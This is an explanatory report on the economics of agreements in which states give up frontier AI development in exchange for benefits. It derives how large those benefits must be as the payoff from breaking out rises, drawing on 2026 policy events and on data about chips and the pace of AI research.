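# Rising breakout payoffs in AI restraint agreements and the benefits needed to match them

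## What is a benefits-for-restraint bargain, and when does a state keep it?

A benefits-for-restraint bargain is an agreement in which one state gives up an activity that another state considers dangerous, and receives something of value for as long as it abstains. States have made such deals over nuclear programmes. In the AI version, one state, the recipient, gives up developing frontier AI (systems at or near the most capable that exist at the time), and another state or group of states, the provider, supplies the benefits.

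The benefits could be money, access to AI systems or computing power. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis list reasons a leading AI state might share these. Most have little to do with restraint, such as speeding up growth in poorer countries or helping them build their own AI industries. But a leading state could also make access conditional on the recipient adopting common rules for AI, and a country that expects a share of the gains has less to fear from "losing" an AI race. A benefits-for-restraint bargain goes much further by requiring the recipient to stay out of frontier development altogether.

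One reason to offer states benefits for restraint is that a halt by the leading states lasts only as long as the states behind them hold back too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), has estimated how long that might be. In its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues guessed that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. These are rough guesses from late 2025, but the argument holds even if they are off by a fair amount. To encourage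 other states to join, Scher and colleagues would offer them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would turn to economic sanctions where encouragement failed.

In their scheme the two leading states stop as well, so they would provide benefits while being restrained themselves. The United States and China could also strike a bargain in which one provides benefits to the other. The recipient faces the same kind of choice in each case, though its gain from leaving may differ a lot.

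### Why nobody else can enforce the deal

An agreement between major powers has to be self-enforcing, which means that each party keeps it out of its own interest. A company that breaks a contract can be sued, but no court can make a major power close its data centres or make another keep sending money.

The recipient's alternative to keeping the agreement is breakout, which means leaving the agreement, openly or secretly, to develop frontier AI. The breakout payoff, D, is what breakout is worth to the recipient after subtracting its costs, its risks and any punishment that follows. Sanctions don't need a separate term in the calculation because the threat of them already lowers D. The recipient's own fear of AI also lowers D.

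Scher and colleagues rely heavily on that fear. They expect other countries to sign once those countries understand the dangers better. In terms of D, they expect a well-informed government to see little payoff from breakout. If they are right, the benefits hardly matter, and a government that saw the payoff as negative would need none at all.

There is some reason to doubt it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI capabilities could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them. The signatories take the danger seriously, yet they describe every company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. That pressure isn't quite the same as a temptation to leave a joint agreement, but both come from the value of having the technology when others might not, and that value seems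 unlikely to vanish once an agreement is signed.

A party's outside option is what it would get if the agreement ended. A recipient that breaks out openly ends the agreement, so its breakout payoff equals its outside option. Secret breakout can be worth more, because the benefits keep arriving until somebody notices. D is the larger of these two payoffs. A self-enforcing agreement must also give the provider more than its own outside option, which is what it would get if it stopped providing the benefits and lived with the consequences. We start with the generous assumption that the provider always provides the benefits, because the recipient's choice is already complicated.

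### The incentive constraint

The recipient gets a prize worth D if it breaks out and a stream of benefits if it complies, where b(t) is the benefit per year at date t. Comparing the two requires a discount rate, r, the yearly rate at which a state marks down future gains. A state with r = 5% values 105 next year at about 100 today. The promised value, V(t), is the discounted value at date t of all the benefits still to come.

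Suppose the benefit is the same amount b every year, without end. Then the promised value is

V = ∫₀^∞ b·e^(−rs) ds = b/r,

where s counts the years from now. The formula is the standard one for a payment that never stops, and there is an easy way to see why it holds. A fund of 100 that earns 5% yields 5 a year for ever. A state that discounts at 5% should therefore be indifferent between receiving 100 today and receiving 5 a year for ever.

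The incentive constraint is the condition that complying is worth at least as much as breaking out. When neither the benefit nor the breakout payoff changes over time, the condition is

b/r ≥ D.

Multiplying both sides by r gives b ≥ rD. A recipient that delays a breakout worth D by one year loses roughly a year's interest on it, rD, so the benefit b must at least cover that loss.

The numbers in this example are the reference's own illustrations, not estimates. Suppose r = 5% and D = 100, in any unit. A benefit of 5 a year has a promised value of 5/0.05 = 100, which is just enough. A benefit of 4 a year has a promised value of 80, so the recipient does better by 20 if it leaves. The provider never hands over anything close to 100 in a single year, but the recipient stays because it expects all the later payments.

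That prospect is worth less to an impatient government. At a discount rate of 10%, the same 5 a year has a promised value of only 50, and the provider would have to pay 10 a year to match a breakout payoff of 100. Leaders who doubt they will be in office in five years may well discount at more than 5%, so the provider needs a rough estimate of the recipient's discount rate as well as its breakout payoff.

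Could the recipient do better by collecting benefits for a while and leaving afterwards? Not in this simple case. If it complies for T years and then breaks out, its total value today is

(1 − e^(−rT))·(b/r) + e^(−rT)·D.

The value of leaving at a later date is a weighted average of b/r, the value of staying forever, and D, the value of leaving today, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. If staying forever beats leaving today, it also beats leaving in year three or year thirty. The parties therefore need to check the constraint only once, at signing.

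The constraint shows whether the recipient has a standing reason to leave an agreement. Governments rarely, if ever, make decisions by dividing b by r, so a state may keep an agreement that fails the test, out of habit or because its ministries disagree about what breakout would bring. It may also misjudge its own prospects and leave an agreement that passes. An agreement that fails might still last, but only if the recipient doesn't act on its reason to leave, which is a weak basis for an AI treaty.

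### When the breakout payoff rises

If improvements in AI raise D from 100 to 150 and nothing else changes, the benefit is still 5 a year and its promised value is still 100. The recipient then gains 50 by leaving.

The agreement has not changed. The provider has delivered the benefits in full and on time, and the recipient has complied and may have signed in good faith. An inspector who visited the day before the breakout would have found nothing wrong. Years of compliance are evidence that 5 a year was enough while D was lower, but they give the provider little evidence that it is enough when D is 150.

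To restore the balance, the provider would have to pay 7.5 a year, 50% more than the parties agreed. That would be enough only if D then stayed constant. If D keeps rising, checking the bargain once at signing is not enough, because a benefit that was generous in the first year can become inadequate even if everyone keeps their promises.

### Where matters stand in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no publicly known agreement binds any state to limit its development of frontier AI, with or without benefits in return.

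The detailed proposals come from outside government. Scher and colleagues published the full text of a draft agreement for a halt led by the United States and China, but conceded that the political will for it did not exist. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which, according to Axios' *First look*, recommends a "verified slowdown" by the two countries that would delay superintelligence to 2040. More modestly, the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, which they argue do not exist yet.

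According to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, major developers had by September rallied behind an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that urged companies to slow down, but policymakers remained divided. Later that month, several world leaders called at the United Nations for limits on the race to superintelligence. In *Statement*, a response from the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls and asked for practical solutions to follow.

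The two governments have agreed to something much narrower. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, listed two results on AI, a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits and a channel for communication about AI incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported for the Associated Press that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

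In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development. Even the incident channel was still an outline in mid-month. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it, which incidents would count or what either government should do after an alert.

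Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, so a state could honour it fully while building the most capable systems in the world.

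The United States has been withholding one benefit it could offer. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Such controls may well lower China's D by making frontier development slower and more expensive, but they add nothing to b. Washington has not publicly offered to relax them in return for restraint. Bessent also said, in the same AsiaOne report, that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip they can buy under licence, as China tries to build its own chip industry. If that is right, offering such chips might not secure much restraint. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, but their unfinished business is mainly about tariffs.

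## Why does the payoff from breaking out rise, and how fast?

Export controls may push China's breakout payoff down, but progress in AI mostly pushes the payoff up, whoever the recipient is. Splitting D into parts makes it easier to see why:

D = pZ − K − X − F.

Z is the prize, or what the recipient would gain from having its own frontier AI, and p is the chance that its attempt succeeds. K is the cost of the programme. X is the expected loss from an AI catastrophe that the breakout might cause, and F is the expected loss from punishment, such as sanctions or sabotage. This breakdown and the numbers used to illustrate it are this report's own.

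The prize grows as the best attainable AI becomes more capable. How p and K change depends on whether the provider has also stopped. If both states halt, the frontier stands still while chips and training methods improve, so reaching it becomes cheaper and easier every year. If the provider continues, the frontier keeps moving, and a recipient that has paused for five years needs far more money to catch up and has a lower chance of getting ahead. Even so, a late, second-rate programme might be worth more than it would have been five years earlier, because second-rate AI will have improved so much.

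The expected loss from catastrophe could rise or fall. More capable AI can do more damage if its makers lose control of it, while better safety research makes losing control less likely. The recipient also has reason to count only the danger that its own breakout adds. If the provider is racing ahead anyway, one more developer may add little danger, whereas a breakout from a worldwide halt could cause the catastrophe.

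The effect of better AI on punishment is just as hard to predict. A provider with better AI can probably detect cheating sooner and retaliate harder. But if a breakout takes six months instead of three years, the provider has less time to respond, and a recipient that succeeds may be too strong to punish.

Small changes in these parts can change D a lot, because D is a large gain minus large costs. Suppose pZ is 200, K is 50, X is 30 and F is 20, so D is 100. If pZ grows by 10%, to 220, D grows by 20%, to 120. If the recipient's government instead comes to believe that X is 90, D drops to 40.

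### How large could the prize be?

Guesses about Z range from a decent commercial advantage to control of the world economy. At the upper end, Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines whether the country that leads in AI could end up producing more than 99% of the world's output through economic growth alone. The essay is openly speculative, but if this is possible, breakout could be worth an enormous amount to a state with a real chance of leading.

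In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. When two countries grow at the same rate, the ratio between the sizes of their economies stays constant. Davidson's main argument is that AGI, here meaning AI that can do physical as well as cognitive work, would break this pattern. Output could go straight into creating more labour, which would produce more output, so growth would speed up as the economy expanded.

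The essay illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start and k sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. An economy that follows it grows at the rate kY, so one that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Take two countries with outputs of 2 and 1, and let k be 0.05 (again the reference's own numbers). They start out growing at 10% and 5% a year. After eight years their outputs are 10 and about 1.7, so the larger country has gone from twice the size of the smaller to six times. A year later it is eleven times the size. In year ten the equation gives the larger country infinite output, so it can only describe a period before some physical limit takes over.

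Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. Output would have to double every couple of years for one country's share to become overwhelming. Davidson thinks much faster doubling is plausible at the limits of technology.

Davidson's argument applies only to a leader with more than half of world output, because countries that trade with each other grow together. With 25%, the United States could not outgrow the other countries if they traded among themselves. Davidson thinks it might pass half, since Britain's share of the world economy rose severalfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies already have more than half between them.

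No country can make advanced chips alone, so a leader that cut off trade would suffer a large temporary loss. In Davidson's example, every country's output falls to a third, but the leader still has more than half of the total. Members of a winning bloc might also worry that some of them would later do the same to the rest. A shared ideology could ease that worry, and a single country would not face it.

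Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. Others can buy the leader's products, take them apart and train AI systems on its models' outputs instead of making every discovery themselves. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside any one country, so companies in the leading country would make a lot of money by deploying their AI abroad. To outgrow the world, the leader's government would have to block many of those sales, which would make its own citizens poorer in the short run. Davidson is unsure how hard that would be and thinks a US-led bloc might block sales to authoritarian countries by extending the existing chip controls.

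A good reply to the copying objection is that copying may be too slow. If the leader's AI does research at a hundred times human speed, engineers elsewhere who still work at human speed might need months to dissect a product that is already obsolete. This reply is much weaker if the copiers have comparable AI, including AI rented from the leader's own companies. So the dispute is largely about how long one country would have such systems to itself.

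Davidson's other argument is that a country could make a temporary lead permanent by using it to seize the solar system's unowned resources, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. But if each country could claim only a share in proportion to its economy, seizing these resources would preserve a lead without enlarging it.

Even if all this is right, it applies to very few recipients. A country with 3% of world output is unlikely to pass 50%, even after a successful breakout. More realistically, it would gain some independence from the leading powers and some bargaining power. China, perhaps with a trading bloc behind it, is one of the few states that could hope to pass 50%. Davidson also deliberately leaves out military intervention, but a government planning a breakout could hardly ignore it, and it belongs in F.

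The ease of copying also affects how much a state gains by developing its own frontier AI. If new technology spreads easily, a state that abstains gets much of the benefit anyway, so developing its own adds little. But if the provider keeps its technology to itself, a state that abstains falls behind, and Z is large. A provider that withholds its technology may therefore have to offer more in return for restraint.

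### Cheaper chips, better methods and faster research

Costs are easier to measure than the payoff. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled about every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold.

In *AI chip production*, Epoch AI estimates how many chips of each type a company sold in a quarter, gives a range, and converts the total into equivalents of Nvidia's H100. For the first quarter of 2024, it estimates that Nvidia sold about 550,000 H100 and H200 chips (range 467,000 to 647,000). Epoch AI is much less sure about the Chinese company Huawei and warns readers not to take the Huawei ranges too literally. This is a problem for a provider bargaining with China, which would need good data on Huawei most.

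Global growth is also a bad guide to what a particular recipient can get. Epoch AI's Venkat Somala estimated that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that without foreign memory chips its share could be around 1% by 2028.

For a buyer with access to the market, the AI chip performance that a dollar buys has risen about 49% a year since 2023, according to the same researcher. Training methods have improved faster. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that new techniques and better data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year.

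Multiplying the two gives a fall of about 4.5-fold a year in the cost of training a model of fixed ability. By this calculation, which is the reference's own, a training programme that costs $10 billion today would cost about $2.2 billion next year, $500 million the year after and $110 million the year after that. This is an optimistic case for the recipient because it assumes access to chips at ordinary prices and the ability to learn the new methods. A state under export controls may have neither.

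Keeping up with a moving frontier has become far more expensive over the same period. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. K therefore falls quickly for a recipient that wants to match a frozen frontier, but rises quickly if the recipient wants to match Anthropic.

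AI has also begun to speed up AI research. Staff of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (summarised in Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The underlying benchmark index gave 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4.

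METR's staff guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and they were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Outsiders can't fully check these judgments because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and some of the speed-up then comes from the extra experiments. Tadepalli borrows a model in which software progress is proportional to

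(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Under this formula, doubling effective labour alone makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, and doubling the speed requires doubling research compute as well. Once Tadepalli counts the growth in research compute, the share of the speed-up due to AI drops below half. The speed-up is just as large on this account, but progress would be easier for a state to slow, because an agreement can limit computing power more easily than ideas.

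The acceleration could compound. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation is naive in part because METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. But if anything like it happened outside an agreement, D could change more in a year than most treaties change in a decade.

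### What would continue under an agreement

A halt on frontier development would stop some of these trends but not others. The last column of the table is this report's own judgement and assumes that both states comply.

| Trend | Recent pace | Under a joint halt on frontier development |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times a year (Epoch AI) | Continues unless the agreement also limits chips |
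| Performance per dollar of AI chips | 49% a year (Epoch AI) | Continues, perhaps more slowly if demand weakens |
| Savings in training cost from better methods | 3 times a year (Epoch AI) | Slows, but continues unless states also restrict research |
| Improvement of one leading company's models | About twice its earlier rate (Bot Mutiny) | Stops at the frontier; existing models still help researchers |

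Chip sales would probably continue because much of the demand has little to do with training frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* pointed out that much of the world's AI computing power is outside the top developers. Those developers also use much of their own to serve customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes slowing AI by changing what companies do with their chips. In its example, the share that goes to research on new capabilities drops from 66% to 20%, while 51% serves customers.

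Data centres that serve customers pay for themselves, which helps make a slowdown affordable. But a state planning to break out could switch them back to research instead of building new ones, and customers would already have covered much of K. The recipient's capacity for breakout would therefore grow along with the permitted AI industry during the agreement.

The recipient could also start from an open-weight model, which anybody can download. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found in October 2026 that the best such model was only six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities. Copies of these models would still be on many hard drives after a halt.

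An agreement could slow these trends by also limiting chips and research. Under a narrower agreement, in which only the recipient abstains, all the trends in the table would continue, and the provider's progress would keep raising both the value of frontier AI and the cost of catching up.

### When fear outweighs the prize

Everything so far has concerned pZ and K. If a government comes to fear catastrophe more, its X rises, and its D could fall even as AI improves. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how bad a catastrophe must be for a state to prefer pausing purely out of self-interest. Two of the seven work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, but the algebra doesn't depend on that.

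The model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each chooses to race or to pause. A state that builds superintelligence safely gets a payoff of 1. If its rival does so instead, it gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. If the winner loses control of its system, both states get −C. A winner that paused always keeps control, while one that raced keeps it with probability s, set at 0.85. The 15% risk of losing control is loosely based on surveys of AI researchers.

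Who is likely to win also depends on the capability gap, Δ, which is the size of the frontrunner's lead, and on σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is small, even a modest lead nearly guarantees victory. The advantage a state gains by racing while its rival pauses depends on B = (1 − s)/σ.

If the rival is pausing, a state does at least as well by pausing too when

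C ≥ [W/(1 − s)]·(1 − e^(−B))·Q − 1,

where Q is the chance that the rival wins if both pause. Putting in numbers shows how much depends on a state's position. Let W be 1, so that the winner takes everything, and let σ be 0.1. Two evenly matched states each have Q = 0.5, and each prefers to pause once C is above about 1.6, that is, once losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. With a gap of 0.2, the laggard faces Q of about 0.88 and pauses only if C is above 3.6. The frontrunner then pauses at any positive C.

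The threshold for evenly matched states drops to about 0.8 if the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1. It rises to about 5.9 if the rival is racing, because a state that pauses alone gives up most of its chance of winning and still faces much of the danger.

Roussel and colleagues sort the possible situations into four worlds. In Safe Harmony both states pause, and in Preemption both race. In Trust each would pause if it could count on the other to do so. In Subversion the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Most recipients of a benefits-for-restraint bargain would be laggards, so a provider should worry most about Subversion, which is where benefits could make a difference.

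A recipient is in a worse position than the model's laggard because it has given up trying to win, while a state that pauses in the model can still win later. If W is 1 and there are no benefits, the recipient's payoff from complying is zero. A win by breakout is worth 0.85 − 0.15C on average, which is positive when C is below about 5.7. In this reference's extension of the model, fear of losing control would be enough to restrain the recipient only if it thought losing control was nearly six times as bad as winning is good.

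By the same arithmetic, successful safety research makes breakout more attractive. Suppose that research during the halt reduces the risk of racing from 15% to 5%. A win is then worth 0.95 − 0.05C, so breakout is attractive whenever C is below 19. The halt is meant to buy time to make AI safer, but each success removes some of the fear that was keeping the recipient in the agreement.

Roussel and colleagues think fear is growing among governments. They point to the open letters of 2023, opinion polls, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, and the new government institutes for AI safety. These are reasonable signs of concern, but a government gives up very little by signing a declaration, and none of this evidence shows that any government puts C above 1.6, let alone 5.7. Donald Trump's reluctance in 2026 to add guardrails suggests that the US government does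 not.

The race in the model is also a single decision made once, and both sides know the value of C. The authors expect that in a version that unfolds over time, a state would pause only until further gains in safety were worth less to it than getting ahead of its rival. A pause could then stop being rational even if nobody had become less afraid.

### What the measurements imply about g

Nobody has measured g, the yearly growth of the breakout payoff D. The figures above describe inputs to AI and the abilities of AI systems. D is the value a particular government puts on a particular gamble, so doubling the world's chips doesn't double it.

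Falling costs, the best-documented trend, can't keep D growing for long. In the earlier example, pZ is 200, K is 50 and the other costs come to 50. If K shrinks 4.5-fold every year and nothing else changes, D rises from 100 to about 139 in the first year, 148 in the second and 149 in the third. Its growth rate falls from 39% in the first year to about 1% in the third, and D can't pass 150, because K can't fall below zero. A recipient could spend its savings on a more ambitious programme, but then the growth in D would come from a larger prize. Growth from the chance of success is also limited, because p can't rise above 1. Over a long agreement, growth in D therefore has to come mostly from Z, which has the least data.

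Measures of capability are closer to Z, but they are also incomplete. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear speed-up on several measures since 2024, but cautioned that tasks whose results are hard to verify may not have sped up as much. Such tasks include running an economy and winning a war.

Even a measure that companies are willing to share can miss large gains in usefulness. After OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using pretraining loss to set common limits, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's record of it. Pretraining loss reflects how well a raw language model compresses text, and it has fallen over time at both companies. But it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a state could make its AI much more useful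 without changing its loss.

The payoff from breaking out may not grow smoothly. If Davidson is roughly right, it stays moderate until AI can do most research and physical work, then rises very steeply for the few states that could lead. If technology spreads easily, the payoff may never rise much. If governments become frightened enough, its growth rate, g, could be negative for years. A single growth rate can be useful for estimating the benefits an agreement would have to provide, but it shouldn't be taken directly from the growth in chip sales.

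The recipient knows more than anyone else about its own fears, plans and prospects, and so about how much breakout is worth to it. But if it expects larger benefits in return for a larger D, it has a strong incentive to exaggerate when the provider asks.

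## How large must the benefits be when the payoff keeps rising?

A provider that knew exactly what breakout was worth to the recipient, now and at every later date, would still have to work out how much benefit to provide and when. The derivations below are this report's own and still assume that the provider always delivers the benefits. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Growth compounds continuously, so a payoff that grows 10% a year rises from 100 to 272 in ten years.

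An agreement can also fail without a rising payoff. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) holds the payoffs fixed and lets breakout become easier as computing power grows.

### Checking the constraint at every date

When nothing changes over time, the parties need to check the incentive constraint only at signing. When D changes, the constraint has to hold at every date t:

V(t) ≥ D(t), where V(t) = ∫_t^∞ b(s)·e^(−r(s−t)) ds.

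Here s is the date of each payment.

To see why this condition is enough, consider a recipient that complies until year T, collects the benefits up to then and breaks out. Its total value today is

V(0) − e^(−rT)·[V(T) − D(T)].

The first term is the value of staying forever. The second is what the recipient loses in year T by swapping its remaining benefits for breakout. If V(T) is at least as large as D(T) for every T, no exit date beats staying forever. If V(T) is smaller in some year, the recipient does better by leaving then, so the provider can't count on permanent restraint.

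The next step is to turn this into a benefit per year. The promised value grows by rV a year as the later benefits come closer, and shrinks by b a year as the provider pays them out. So V′ = rV − b, where V′ is the yearly change in V. The provider promises as little as possible when V equals D at every date, and substituting D for V gives

b = rD − D′.

Here rD is the interest that the recipient loses by delaying breakout for a year, as before. D′ is the growth in the payoff over that year, which partly makes up for the delay. If D grows at a steady rate g below r, then D′ is gD and the benefit has to be

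b(t) = (r − g)·D(t).

If r = 5%, g = 3% and D(0) = 100, the required benefit starts at 2 a year and grows by 3% a year, reaching 2.7 after ten years and 4.9 after thirty. If D did not grow, the benefit would have to be 5 a year from the start.

A rising breakout payoff lowers the first benefit needed because the later benefits are larger, and the recipient would lose all of them by leaving today. A benefit that started at 2 and stayed there would be worth only 40. With 3% growth, the stream is worth 2/(0.05 − 0.03) = 100, exactly as much as breakout. But more than half of that 100 comes from benefits due after year thirty, compared with less than a quarter for a level stream of 5, and a government may well doubt that such distant benefits will arrive.

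### The discounted peak

If D grows faster than r, the formula gives a negative b. With r = 5% and g = 10%, the recipient would start by paying the provider 5 a year, in effect leaving a deposit that it would lose by breaking out. Few governments would pay to give up frontier AI. We therefore assume that benefits can't be negative and that the provider can't take back what it has already paid.

The package at signing then includes all the benefits due after any date t, and perhaps some due before it. V(0) is therefore at least e^(−rt)·V(t), which must in turn be at least e^(−rt)·D(t). Since this is true for every t,

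V(0) ≥ the highest value that e^(−rt)·D(t) ever reaches.

This highest value, the discounted peak, is what breakout would be worth today if the recipient could choose the best date for it. A package that only matches the value of an immediate breakout is too small if a later one would be worth much more.

No finite package of benefits is enough if D grows at r or faster forever. If D grows faster than r, the discounted payoff rises without limit. If D grows at exactly r, the discounted payoff stays at 100, but the remaining benefits in any finite package, discounted to today, are eventually worth less than that.

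This makes a patient government harder to satisfy in one respect, because it cares more about the enormous payoff in the distant future. If D grew by 8% a year without end, a stream of benefits starting at 2 a year would keep a recipient that discounts at 10% in the agreement, but no stream would keep one that discounts at 5%.

No payoff can grow that fast forever, if only because the world's resources are finite. In practice, the benefits needed depend on how large D is when its growth slows. Suppose r is 5%, and D grows by 10% a year from 100 for ten years and then stays at 272. The discounted payoff peaks in year ten, at 272·e^(−0.5) = 165. The smallest sufficient stream of benefits provides nothing for ten years and 13.6 a year after that, and is worth 165 today. A level stream of 13.6 a year from the start would also keep the recipient in the agreement, but it would be worth 272 today,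 which is 107 more than the provider needs to give.

Even the cheapest stream of benefits is worth 65 more to the recipient than an immediate breakout. The provider can't avoid this excess because the promised value must reach 272 by year ten, and the recipient counts that promise from the day it signs.

The table shows how the package changes if the same growth lasts for a shorter or longer time.

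| Years of 10% growth | Payoff once growth stops | Least value of the package today | Yearly benefit once growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 165 | 128 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 272 | 165 | 13.6 |
| 20 | 739 | 272 | 37 |
| 30 | 2,009 | 448 | 100 |

The level at which the payoff flattens matters more than how fast it is growing now. In every row, D grows by 10% in the first year, so a provider that measured only D's current growth couldn't tell whether it needed a package worth 128 or 448. By comparison, a single year of 40% growth followed by none would take D to 149 and require a package worth 142.

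This result is fairly reassuring about falling training costs. In the earlier example, cheaper training raised D by 39% in the first year but could never push it above 150. At r = 5%, D's discounted value peaks a year and a half after signing, at about 134, and the benefit would never need to exceed 7.5 a year. A growing prize is much harder to plan for. If a recipient's prize followed Davidson's equation, the size of the package would depend mostly on the physical limit that ended the growth, and nobody knows where that limit is.

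### When the benefits fall behind

A provider may agree to raise the benefits every year, but too slowly. Suppose r is 10%, and D starts at 100 and grows by 6% a year. The benefit starts at 12 a year and grows at h = 2%. At signing, the promised benefits are worth b(0)/(r − h) = 12/0.08 = 150, which is more than the starting D of 100, so the deal looks generous.

The promised value then grows by 2% a year while D grows by 6%. D catches up when e^(0.04t) = 1.5, in year 10.1, with both worth about 184. From then on, staying forever is worth less than leaving.

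The recipient would nevertheless be making a mistake if it left in year 10.1, because it can also leave later. Waiting another year brings it the benefit b and growth of gD in the payoff, and costs it interest of rD. Waiting therefore pays as long as

b(t) > (r − g)·D(t).

In year 10.1 the benefit is 14.7 and the right-hand side is 7.3, so a year's delay is still worthwhile. The two sides become equal in year 27.5, when 12·e^(0.02t) = 4·e^(0.06t). Breakout is then worth 520, twice the remaining benefits.

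The next table gives the value at signing of four possible plans.

| When the recipient leaves | Benefits collected | Breakout | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Year 10.1 | 83 | 67 | 150 |
| Year 27.5 | 133 | 33 | 167 |
| Never | 150 | 0 | 150 |

A recipient that did this arithmetic at signing would plan to comply for 27 years and then leave, because that leaves it better off than either leaving at once or staying forever. When D was constant, it could gain nothing by collecting benefits first and breaking out later.

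Investors have a similar choice when they can't undo a project. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, give the example of a canal through the Everglades. Building it would permanently damage the ecology, but a government that waits can still build it later. A rule of building once benefits exceed costs leaves out this advantage of waiting. Under assumptions they call surprisingly reasonable, it can be best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

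In their model, waiting is valuable largely because the future is uncertain. The recipient in the example knows what will happen, and waits because it keeps receiving benefits while the payoff grows. Uncertainty about D would give it a further reason to wait, because a government that complies this year can still break out next year but may never get the agreement back once it has broken out.

When D grows faster than r, the recipient does better by waiting, even if the benefits are zero. In the earlier example, the payoff grows by 10% a year for ten years and r is 5%. Without any benefits, the recipient could get 100 by leaving at signing, or the equivalent of 165 by leaving in year ten. It would therefore comply for ten years and leave when the growth stopped. The provider would get ten years of restraint without providing any benefits, and might easily conclude that the recipient had lost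 interest in frontier AI.

If the opportunity to break out is sure to last, rapid AI progress can delay breakout. The recipient has most reason to leave when progress slows, because it no longer has a better breakout to wait for.

An agreement with an end date can make use of this. Suppose the restraint lasts ten years, after which the recipient may legally develop frontier AI. If that freedom is worth 272 in year ten, the same as breakout, the recipient needs no benefits. The freedom would probably be worth less, because other states would also be free to restart. If it were worth only 100, the recipient would do better by breaking out the day before the agreement ended, unless it expected a payment of about 172 for completing the term. That payment would be worth 104 at signing.

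### How a foreseen exit can end the deal early

The provider can also work out that the recipient in the lagging example will leave in year 27.5. It might prefer to act first, say in year 27, by stopping the benefits and preparing for a race. A recipient that expects this has no reason to stay past year 27, because without benefits its payoff grows by only 6% a year while it discounts at 10%. It would rather leave just before the provider acts, which gives the provider a reason to act earlier still and the recipient a reason to leave before that.

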